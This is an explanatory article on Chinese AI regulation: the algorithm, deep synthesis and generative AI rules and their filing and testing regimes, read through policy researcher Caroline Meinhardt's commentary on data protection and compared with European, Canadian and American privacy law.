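# Caroline Meinhardt on China's AI governance and generative AI rules

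## Who Caroline Meinhardt is and what China's AI rules require

Caroline Meinhardt is a policy researcher at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). She studies how governments regulate artificial intelligence, and she spent five years as a China analyst before joining Stanford. She has published little on Chinese AI regulation under her own name. The main piece is a four-paragraph comment on the generative AI rules that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), drafted in April 2023. The CAC based that draft largely on tools from two earlier sets of rules, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media, so her comment is hard to follow without them.

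Meinhardt has a degree in Chinese Studies from Cambridge. She began as a project consultant in Beijing for the public affairs firm APCO Worldwide, where she advised multinational companies on Chinese regulation. She then worked on industrial policy and global supply chains at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, according to her MERICS staff page, *Caroline Meinhardt*. Her profile at DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, also lists a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. She took a master's in International Policy at Stanford, was a student editor at DigiChina in spring 2022, and then joined Stanford HAI. Her HAI staff page, *Caroline Meinhardt*, lists her current post as Senior Policy Research Manager.

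Her publications on China, data and national control of AI are these:

- April 2023: a comment, signed by her alone, in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of specialists on the draft rules.
- February 2024: *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a white paper with Jennifer King.
- December 2025: *Beyond DeepSeek*, with Sabina Nong, Graham Webster, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning, on China's open-weight models (models whose learned parameters anyone may download).
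- February 2026: *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma*, with Juan N. Pava, Elena Cryst and James Landay.
- July 2026: *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, with Pava, Caroline Yee and Landay.

Meinhardt appears to have published nothing under her name on the two earlier sets of rules, at either MERICS or DigiChina. The published analysis of them is by other people.

### The recommendation algorithm provisions

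The CAC published a draft of the first set in August 2021. It issued the final text that December with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator, and the provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. They bind companies that use algorithms to supply information to internet users in mainland China. Article 2, in the English text by Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Translation* (2022), names five kinds of algorithm: those for generating content, personalising it, ranking it, filtering searches, and dispatching and decision-making. These include the algorithms behind news feeds, search engines, online shops and courier dispatch systems. The provisions do not cover the state's own algorithms, as Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology law at Leiden, pointed out when the draft appeared, in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*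 (2021).

China started regulating AI with recommendation algorithms because of a dispute over a news app, according to Matt Sheehan (2024) in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his company's app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. Its algorithm matched readers with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied in an editorial that editors were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. State media kept up the criticism through 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. On Sheehan's account, the party had always been able to hold some person responsible for featuring a story, but no person chose the stories in a feed ranked by software.

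The content duties address this worry directly. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 requires them to keep a way to intervene manually so that front pages, hot searches and pop-up windows carry approved material. The rules also protect consumers and workers in ways that have little to do with propaganda.

Article 17 requires providers to offer either a version of the service that does not target users' individual characteristics or a convenient switch that turns recommendation off. Users may also select or delete the tags the service uses to profile them, and a provider whose algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights must give that person an explanation. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, commenting on the draft for DigiChina, doubted that the tags would give people much control. On Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, explicit tags are a small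 part of what the algorithm uses, and which videos a person watches and for how long matter at least as much. She expected turning personalisation off to be the only real choice, and could not imagine many people doing so.

Article 21 forbids "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms of trade based on a consumer's habits. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the same DigiChina discussion, described the practice behind the rule, in which platforms estimated how much each customer was willing to pay and charged more to returning customers and owners of expensive phones. The provisions do not define which differences are reasonable.

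The clause on gig workers has the best-documented history. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled about 98 percent of Chinese food delivery, and their algorithms set routes, deadlines and pay for some six million drivers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation describing drivers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid fines for lateness. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces how the resulting outcry led to regulation. In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" for delivery times with a "moderate" one. A month later the CAC's draft included a clause on dispatch algorithms, which became Article 20 of the final text and requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu*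 article prompted the clause. Meanwhile, police detained drivers who tried to organise strikes.

Meituan has since declared to the CAC that its system calculates four delivery times and shows the customer the longest, and an engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. This is decent evidence that the companies reacted, but not that drivers' working conditions improved. Sheehan did not set out to measure those conditions, though from what he had heard they remained gruelling.

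The penalties are light. Under Article 31, regulators first warn a company that breaches the opt-out, filing or certain other duties. They fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000 at the time) only if it refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. Article 31 doesn't cover the articles on workers and pricing; for those, Article 32 refers regulators to other laws. Creemers had called the draft's maximum fine of 30,000 yuan minimal for companies with billions in turnover, and the higher figure hardly changes that. A three-week block on downloads would threaten an app much more than either fine.

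### The deep synthesis provisions

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to make or alter text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security signed the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023.

The first push for regulation again came from a scandal. In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the clip went viral. That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and it quickly drew criticism over privacy and misinformation. The CAC responded in November with rules on online audio and video that required labels on fabricated footage. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried reaction, and their wording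 was too vague to settle much.

The broader term came from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and had commercial plans for AI-generated media. In May 2020, its research institute published a report proposing "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". Regulators adopted the term and applied it to much more than face-swapping. Sheehan suspects that Tencent's effort partly backfired, though he allows that the CAC may have planned broad rules anyway. Article 23 lists question-and-answer dialogue among the technologies covered, so China had rules for chatbots on paper five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

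The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, places duties on companies that offer deep synthesis services and on the "technical supporters" that supply them with the technology. App stores and users have duties too. Providers must verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile number, and must review users' inputs and the resulting outputs.

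The rules require two kinds of label. Under Article 16, everything a user makes or edits with the service must carry a technical mark that does not interfere with its use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public, such as simulated conversation, voice imitation and face-swapping. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove either label.

Article 14 covers consent for the use of a person's face or voice. A provider of a face-editing tool must prompt users to notify the person whose face they are editing and to obtain that person's separate consent, but the article does not require the provider to check that users have done so.

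### How a face-swap feature gets its filing number

Both sets of rules include two procedures, algorithm filing and security assessment. Algorithm filing is the duty to register details of an algorithm with the CAC, in a system some writers call the algorithm registry. A security assessment is a review of the risks a service poses. Suppose a company runs a short-video app, has already filed the algorithm behind its personalised feed, and wants to add a tool that puts any face from a user's photographs into a film clip.

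1. The company asks whether the service has "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", since the filing duty depends on it. Neither set of provisions defines these phrases. An app on which strangers' clips can spread to millions would almost certainly qualify.
2. It carries out a security assessment. Article 15 of the deep synthesis provisions demands one for any tool that edits faces or voices, and the company may do the work itself or hire a professional body. Article 20 supplies a second ground, because the company is adding a new function to a service that can sway opinion. That leads to rules which the CAC issued in 2018. Under these, as the legal publisher Lexis China summarises them, the provider assesses itself and bears responsibility for the result.
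3. Within ten working days of launch it files through the CAC's online system. Article 19 of the deep synthesis provisions, in the translation held by CYRILLA, sends providers to the filing procedure of the recommendation algorithm provisions. The company gives its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If another firm supplies the face-swap model, that firm files as well.
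4. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are not, it refuses and explains why.
5. The company displays the number in its app with a link to the public entry. App stores have to check the assessment and the filing, and must act against a service that breaks the rules, by refusing to list it or by taking it down.
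6. Any change to the filed details starts another ten-day clock. If inspectors later find a larger security risk, they can ask the company to suspend the feature or stop registering new users.

The public sees very little of this. When the CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, the one for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo described a sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity multiplied by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the screenshots in the system's user manual and found that companies must give the regulator more. They must name every open-source and self-built dataset behind the algorithm, with its source, state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment. Sheehan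 and Du found no sign that the CAC gets the code or direct access to the algorithm. It is also unclear whether officials could have used such access in those years, since ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors in one meeting to explain to the CAC how their algorithms worked.

Under the rules as written, filing is not a form of licence, since step 4 depends only on whether the documents are complete. But after chatbots arrived in 2023, Sheehan reports, regulators began to withhold acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe. In October of that year, a Chinese standards body proposed numerical tests for a model to pass before filing. Objectionable material had to stay below 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of the answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. For a chatbot developer, a filing on those terms is in effect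 a permit. It is less clear whether officials treat an ordinary face-swap filing as strictly.

### Personal data and the rules added since

The faces in the example are personal information, so a third body of law applies. China's general data privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), has been in force since November 2021, and both sets of provisions cite it as part of their legal basis. In her contribution to the DigiChina forum, Meinhardt wrote that the law requires companies to give notice and obtain consent before they collect personal data, and to collect only the minimum needed for a specified purpose. The company behind the face-swap tool must therefore tell people what it will do with their photographs and get their agreement before collecting them. If it needs only one photograph to make a clip, it may not collect the rest of the user's album.

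These protections mainly restrict companies. In Creemers's view, both the PIPL and the algorithm rules tend to strengthen people's rights as consumers and employees while avoiding strong, enforceable rights against the state. Sheehan reaches the same judgement about Chinese data and AI rules as a whole. This matters for any comparison with European privacy law, because a Chinese rule can be strict on technology companies and still leave the government's own use of data largely unrestricted.

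Since then, regulators have mostly added to the existing rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, compares the filing system to scaffolding because having such a tool makes each new regulation easier to build. The CAC's rules on generative AI services, issued in draft in April 2023 and in final form that July, used the filing system again. Labelling measures followed in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which three other government bodies co-signed in March 2025 and which took effect that September. Their first article cites the recommendation algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions among its legal foundations. The measures expand the two layers of the 2022 text into a more detailed system, with some labels that people can see or hear and others in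 a file's metadata.

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen ethical norms and risk monitoring. The article sets out policy more than duties for companies, but it puts AI into a national statute, which ranks above the CAC's own rules. In April 2026 regulators again targeted a particular product, with measures on human-like AI companions, chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. They had already addressed a related concern in Article 8 of the recommendation algorithm provisions, which forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction.

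As of December 2026, China has no general AI law in force. In 2023 Sheehan expected the country to produce one in the years ahead, and in early 2024 he said it was still debating whether to have one.

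## Her reading of the 2023 generative AI draft as a data protection rule

The CAC published the Draft Measures, its proposed rules for generative AI services, on 11 April 2023. In DigiChina's 19 April forum on the draft, Meinhardt called it a clear sign that the Chinese government was ready to restrict the mass collection and processing of data behind generative AI. Most other contributors were more interested in censorship, liability or industrial policy.

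Meinhardt's argument starts from the fact that companies build these models by scraping enormous amounts of material from the web, some of it personal. The PIPL already limited what companies could collect. The Draft Measures repeated that the PIPL applies and added duties specific to generative AI on the quality of training data, consent, user input, and disclosure of data sources. Meinhardt thought these duties were demanding and put large-scale scraping in doubt. She was unsure whether officials could enforce such vague rules, or whether companies could obey them and still offer a product. But she expected the rules to give strong leverage to officials, who could shut down a service as soon as they found a privacy violation. She suggested that China may have wanted to prevent the kind of breaches for which European and Canadian regulators were then investigating OpenAI.

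### What the draft required

Most of this account matches DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), which prints an English translation with the Chinese original. Article 5 made providers responsible for personal information and for the content their products generate, and it counted companies that only offer access to a model through a programming interface as providers. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling who also wrote for the forum, compared this role to that of a "data controller" in EU law, the party responsible for how personal data is used.

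Article 7 made providers responsible for the legality of their training data's sources and required them to be able to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Meinhardt counts this second duty among those that protect personal information, which is a stretch, since it applies equally to data that contains none, such as a chemistry textbook. Her account of consent is closer to the text but leaves out half of the clause. Article 7 required the consent of the people concerned *or* compliance with other conditions set by law. Article 13 of the PIPL, for example, allows reasonable use of personal information that is already lawfully public. Scraping therefore carries less legal risk than her summary implies, though a company would still have to argue that training a commercial model is a reasonable use.

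The draft was stricter about user inputs than she reported. She mentions limits on storing identifying inputs and on sharing them with other users, but Article 11 barred providers from passing inputs to "others", a term broad enough to include advertisers and business partners. She does not mention that it also banned profiling users based on their inputs, which was probably the draft's strongest privacy clause. However, other laws could override the article, and Article 9 required users to give their real identities.

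It is harder to confirm her claim that providers would have to tell users about the sources and characteristics of their training data. Article 17 required providers to supply information that could influence users' trust or choices, including the source, scale, type and quality of the data, "in accordance with the requirements of" the CAC and other departments. It does not specify who should receive this information. Her reading is reasonable, since the information can hardly affect users' trust if they never see it, but the clause could equally mean that providers must report to a regulator on request.

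She overstated how quickly officials could close a service. Article 20 referred them first to penalties in existing laws, including the PIPL. Where those laws had none, officials had to start with warnings and orders to correct the violation. They could suspend or terminate a service, and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, only if the provider refused to comply or the violation was serious. The PIPL already had penalties for privacy violations, so Article 20 added little for those cases. Article 6 probably mattered more, because it required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before a service could open to the public. Officials with doubts about a dataset could act at that stage.

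### Other readings in the same forum

Helen Toner also singled out Article 7, because the deep synthesis provisions had barely touched on training data. She thought strict rules might push Chinese teams to develop better filters, which could eventually help them against less careful foreign competitors. But the amount of available data already limited the size of the best models, and she thought Chinese companies would most likely struggle to assemble the datasets they needed to keep up. Toner's forecast and Meinhardt's both depend on officials applying Article 7 more or less as written.

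Paul Triolo saw the draft as a product of alarm among China's censors, who for more than two decades had blocked websites and searched for forbidden words. He argued that keyword filtering would not work on chatbots, which compose a new answer to every question. Companies would have to build political limits into the model, partly by choosing its training data and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. On this account, the training data rules are a means of censorship. Triolo doubted that the CAC's content officials had the technical knowledge for the job, and he expected the rules to work at first mainly as a deterrent.

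Rogier Creemers found little in the draft surprising. Since gaining primary authority over online content in 2014, the CAC had issued similar rules for one kind of content after another, with the same lists of banned material, liability for large service providers and security requirements. He expected regulation and industrial policy to steer Chinese companies towards narrower products. Baidu, for instance, had announced partnerships with carmakers and makers of household goods for its chatbot Ernie, and people rarely ask a chatbot in a car about politics.

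On balance, the text supports Triolo and Creemers. Article 4 begins with socialist values and banned political content, and only Article 11 deals solely with users' data. Articles 4, 5, 7 and 13 mention personal information alongside other matters. Meinhardt could still be right, because a rule written mainly for censors may also restrict data collection, but only if officials use the privacy clauses. In that case, companies should face trouble over how they obtained their data, rather than over their chatbots' output, as Triolo's account would suggest.

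### A request to remove personal information

Meinhardt's example of an unworkable duty was the complaint mechanism in Article 13. She asked how companies would respond to people who wanted their personal information revised, masked or removed, and how they could promise to make those changes in their training data.

Suppose a woman discovers that a chatbot gives her home address to anyone who asks. The company scraped the address from an old forum post. It can search its stored training data and delete the post, although the search may miss copies on other sites and different spellings of the address. Deletion keeps the post out of the next model trained on that dataset but doesn't change the current model, which doesn't look anything up in the dataset when it answers.

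The company can also filter the chatbot's outputs to block any answer containing the address. This is quick, and the woman can see the effect at once. But the model can still produce the address, and a determined user may extract it by asking for one part at a time. If the company has released the model's parameters, anyone can run it without the filter.

Removing the address from the trained model is the difficult part, because training spreads each document's influence across a vast number of parameters and leaves no single entry to erase. The sure method is to retrain the model from scratch without the post, but no company would accept that expense for one request. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a trained model to behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. It is hard to prove that these methods have worked, because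 a model that leaves the address out of one answer may include it in another.

Article 13 required providers to "promptly handle" such requests, without specifying where the deletion had to happen. The Chinese word for "masking", *pingbi*, also means blocking, so an output filter might have been enough. Article 15 went further when generated content broke the rules. It gave the provider three months to prevent a repeat by means such as further training, which would have meant changing the model but not retraining it from scratch. Under Article 47 of the PIPL, a company that cannot technically delete personal information must stop processing it, except to store and protect it. It is unclear how a company could do that with an address somewhere in the parameters its model uses for every answer. Meinhardt's objection is therefore strong for trained models but much weaker for datasets and outputs.

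### What changed in the final version

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, in July 2023. The table compares the draft with AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an archived English translation.

| Subject | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
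| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Personal data in training | Consent or another legal ground | Consent or another legal ground |
| Accuracy of outputs | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
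| User inputs | Limits on storage and sharing; ban on profiling | Limits on storage and sharing; ban on collecting unnecessary personal information |
| Individual requests | Revise, delete or mask | Access, copy, revise, supplement or delete |
| Details of training data | Providers supply them as regulators require; no recipient named | Providers explain them to regulators during inspections |
| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public |
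| Penalties where other laws have none | Warning or correction order, then suspension or termination and a fine | Warning, criticism or correction order, then suspension |

Toner thought it unusual that the draft held researchers to rules written for products, and noticed that every later article addressed only providers. The draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering development only where it leads to a public service, which would remove most of the contradiction. The final text settled the question by exempting organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company can scrape data and train a model privately without falling under the Interim Measures, though the PIPL still applies. Once it launches a public service, it is responsible for the training data under Article 7. A rule aimed chiefly at mass data collection would more naturally have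 applied from the point of collection.

Neither the draft nor the final text defined "the public," which left some doubt about whether the rules covered services sold only to companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* had pointed out that the earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic media applied to services for both individuals and businesses.

The CAC weakened the demands that companies would have found hardest to meet. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, had objected in the forum that language models learn patterns without identifying what is true, so requiring all output to be true would burden every developer. The final text only requires providers to improve accuracy. The CAC weakened the duty on data quality in the same way but left the consent clause almost unchanged.

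The changes to the draft removed some protections for users and added others. Inside Privacy (2023), Covington & Burling's data protection blog, lists the ban on profiling, the real-name check and the three-month retraining deadline among the deletions. The Library of Congress (2023) also records that a service agreement between provider and user replaced the real-name duty in Article 9. Chatbot users gained little anonymity from this change, because the identity checks in the deep synthesis provisions still apply to them. Individuals also gained rights to see and copy their data.

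Meinhardt's expectation about transparency did not come true as she stated it. Article 19 requires providers to explain the sources and types of their training data to inspecting authorities, who must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The article does not entitle users to the same information.

### The tests behind the wording

China's national cybersecurity standards committee removed some of the vagueness she complained of in February 2024, when it issued a technical document, TC260-003. The document finalized the numerical tests the committee had proposed the previous October. Providers submit their test results when they file. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

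Before and after collecting from a source, a provider must check that no more than 5 percent of the source's content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and 96 percent of those items must be free of 31 listed risks. Keyword searches and other software check at least 10 percent of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent. The 90 percent pass mark for outputs applies to at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank. A test for excessive caution allows the model to refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history.

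Only two of the 31 risks concern privacy or personal information. Eight fall under "socialist core values", a heading that includes subversion, separatism, violence and false information. The test bank needs at least 50 questions for each of those eight and at least 20 for each privacy risk, for minimum totals of 400 and 40. A cautious company could write more, but these minimums fit Triolo's reading better than Meinhardt's.

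TC260-003 also allows web scraping with conditions, a much smaller threat to the practice than Meinhardt saw in the draft. A company may train on pages it scrapes if it keeps records and respects sites that forbid automated collection, for instance through robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may visit. It may not collect personal information from someone who has refused. To train on what users type, it needs a record of their authorisation and must let them turn this off within four clicks of the main screen.

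The national standard that followed comes closer to her view. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The standard keeps the thresholds of 96, 98 and 90 percent and adds a separate test for personal information. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and the company must have consent or another legal ground for any personal information they contain. Every item has to pass this test, while 160 items out of 4,000 can fail the general one.

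That is a demanding standard for scraped text. If one item in 1,000 contained personal data without a legal ground, the chance of drawing 4,000 clean items would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 percent. If the rate were one in 10,000, the dataset would pass about two times in three, even though a set of a billion items would contain 100,000 violations. The result depends heavily on how readily assessors accept a legal ground other than consent, because names are common on the web and hardly anyone has agreed to their use in training.

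The standard may also be stricter on paper than in practice. The prefix GB/T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, and the sampling methods are in an appendix "for reference". CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's tougher provisions in an industry where competition is fierce and new models appear often. The standard also doesn't solve the problem of the woman's address. It mentions machine unlearning only as a way to deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

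### Registrations and penalties

The rules have not kept companies out of the market. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration with local offices, for products that call a model already on file. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so both grew by roughly 500 in ten months. The counts leave out companies that failed or gave up, and they do not test Toner's prediction, which was about the size of datasets.

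The enforcement figures do not show how often regulators act over personal data. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. These totals do not distinguish between products that might have generated banned content or misused personal data and those whose providers might have skipped the required filing. The bulletin's February issue reports a more specific action, a crackdown on false information that people had spread without AI labels, but that case concerned content and labelling. Meinhardt's reading depends most on whether the CAC has ever penalised a company over the personal data in its training set, which remains an open question.

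## How Chinese, European and American rules treat training data

In April 2023, Meinhardt suggested that China might be trying to prevent the kind of violations OpenAI was being investigated for. Those investigations were only weeks old. Canadian regulators have since found that OpenAI broke privacy law, while a court in Rome annulled Italy's fine without deciding whether the company had done anything wrong.

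### How the OpenAI investigations ended

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the service from processing Italians' data. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) describes the changes OpenAI made to get the ban lifted in April. The company explained how it trained on personal data, offered a form for opting out, and let users erase information about themselves that they considered inaccurate, though it said that correcting the information was technically impossible.

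The Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and told people too little about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, a company answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its European base. The Irish regulator took on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, and the court held that the Italian case should have moved to Ireland. The judge examined only this one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The Irish regulator could still decide whether the training was lawful, but the ruling sets no timetable.

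The Canadian case began with a complaint in April 2023 and became a joint investigation by the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators. Their report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information, including health conditions, political views and details about children, and had not obtained valid consent. They also found that it had done too little about false statements and had not given everyone an effective way to correct or delete their data.

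The regulators disagreed about whether OpenAI had since fixed the problems. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because the company had retired the old models and now masks names, phone numbers and similar details in its training data. British Columbia and Alberta considered theirs unresolved because models built on scraped data contravene their stricter consent rules, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* explains. Quebec also left the question of consent open. OpenAI now blocks some public figures' personal details from appearing in answers, using the output filter described in the earlier example of the woman's address.

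The Canadian findings on consent, accuracy and deletion closely match duties in the Draft Measures, so Meinhardt was right that the Chinese text addressed the same problems. Her suggestion about motive is weaker, because the Italian ban came only twelve days before the CAC published its draft, which is very little time to write a regulation. Events in Italy may have influenced a clause or two, but they probably did not prompt the draft.

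### Why King and Meinhardt think individual rights are not enough

Meinhardt and Jennifer King, a privacy scholar at Stanford HAI, published their white paper in February 2024 on whether existing privacy laws could protect people as AI companies sought ever more data. They concluded that the laws would help but provide far too little protection.

Most of these laws derive from the Fair Information Practices (FIPs), five principles that a US government committee proposed in 1973 for computerised records about citizens. Under them, no organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it, to stop it from using the information for a new purpose without their consent, and to correct mistakes. The organisation must also keep the data reliable and guard against misuse. The OECD, an intergovernmental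 body, expanded the list to eight in 1980, including a limit on data collection.

The GDPR makes these principles binding. Data minimisation means a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and purpose limitation means it may not reuse that data in incompatible ways. The company also needs one of six legal bases to process the data. Consent is the strictest, because people can withdraw it. "Legitimate interest" is the most flexible, because it lets a company process data it needs for its business without asking first, provided it informs people, lets them object and does not seriously affect their rights.

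The United States had no general federal privacy law when King and Meinhardt wrote. A 2022 bill would have limited data collection to what was necessary and proportionate, but it never reached a House floor vote. Twelve states had passed their own privacy laws by 2023. California's, the most far-reaching, lets people see, delete and correct their data and opt out of its sale. The law also includes data minimisation and purpose limitation, and gives a specialised agency the power to write and enforce rules. But it generally allows companies to collect adults' data until they object, whereas the GDPR requires a legal basis from the start.

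King and Meinhardt think both systems still treat data collection as normal. The 1973 committee assumed that a state needs records about its citizens, for taxes or benefits, and later lawmakers extended that assumption to private companies. The committee also assumed that a person would deal with one known record-keeper. Today hundreds of companies may hold someone's data, many of them unknown to that person, and few people have time to send requests to them all.

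Even someone who had the time could not prevent harms that come from other people's data. Suppose an insurer trains a model on the shopping records of customers who agreed to share them, and the model links certain purchases and neighbourhoods to illness. A man who lives in one of those neighbourhoods gets a higher quote, even though he never shared his records and has no data in the training set to delete. If the model raises quotes for a whole neighbourhood or ethnic group, it can deepen existing inequality without violating any one person's right to consent or deletion. King and Meinhardt also describe a slower harm, in which people whose data is constantly collected stop expecting privacy at all.

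This is a strong argument against relying on individual requests, but a weaker one against laws based on the FIPs, because regulators can also use those laws on everyone's behalf. The Canadian investigation started with one person's complaint and ended with filters on the data used to train later models. King and Meinhardt mention that the US Federal Trade Commission made several companies delete models trained on improperly acquired data. Neither remedy would help the man with the insurance quote, though, if the insurer had obtained its data lawfully.

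They discuss China only briefly, describing the PIPL as heavily inspired by the GDPR and built on many of the same principles, but say that in practice it leaves state surveillance unchecked. They also find its effect on Chinese AI hard to judge, because the government tends to use it as a political tool. They cite the record fine on the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022, which officials justified partly by the company's illegal collection of data, including facial recognition data. This is more cautious than Meinhardt's comment ten months earlier. If officials choose their targets for political reasons, their power to close services over privacy violations is little indication of how well the law protects privacy.

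### Three proposals

King and Meinhardt would require companies to ask permission before collecting more data than a service needs, and would start every account on its most private setting. They cite Apple's decision to make iPhone apps get users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. By one estimate, about 70 percent of users refused. Critics would object that AI developers would lose much of their data. King and Meinhardt accept that some progress might slow, but think this could be an advantage. They worry more that consent requests will become as tiresome as Europe's cookie banners, so they want software to communicate people's choices automatically. Opt-in rules would still do little about scraping, because the author of an old forum post never deals with the company that copies it.

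King and Meinhardt propose oversight of the whole supply chain for scraped and purchased data, from the creation of a dataset to its deletion. Developers would have to document where their data came from and whether any individuals it concerned had consented. The main objection is that a company can document a bad dataset and then train on it anyway. King and Meinhardt concede that documentation methods are immature and that nobody can yet say when a dataset's documentation should be grounds for not building a system. They also acknowledge that it is hard for ethically sourced data to compete with free data, and they call for public investment in such datasets.

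The most ambitious proposal is for data intermediaries, such as trusts or cooperatives, that would exercise people's data rights and negotiate with companies on behalf of many members. One modest precedent is Permission Slip, an app from the US group Consumer Reports that sends companies requests to delete a user's data or stop selling it. But a larger system would need technical standards that barely exist. The GDPR has given people a right to move their data between services since 2018, but moving a social media history to a competitor is still largely impractical. An intermediary without strict legal duties to its members could also become another data broker. And the insurer in the example could still draw the same conclusions about everyone else if enough members were willing to license their records.

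### What the laws require now

In early 2024, King and Meinhardt pointed out that developers in the EU and the United States had no duty to report where their training data came from. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and must be published by the time the model enters the EU market. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, explains that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

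California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022 and requires a public summary on twelve topics, among them the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes personal information. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its law on unfair competition. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013 as compelled speech and a forced disclosure of trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. That court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

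The table below comes from the laws themselves and is not Meinhardt's comparison.

| Subject | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
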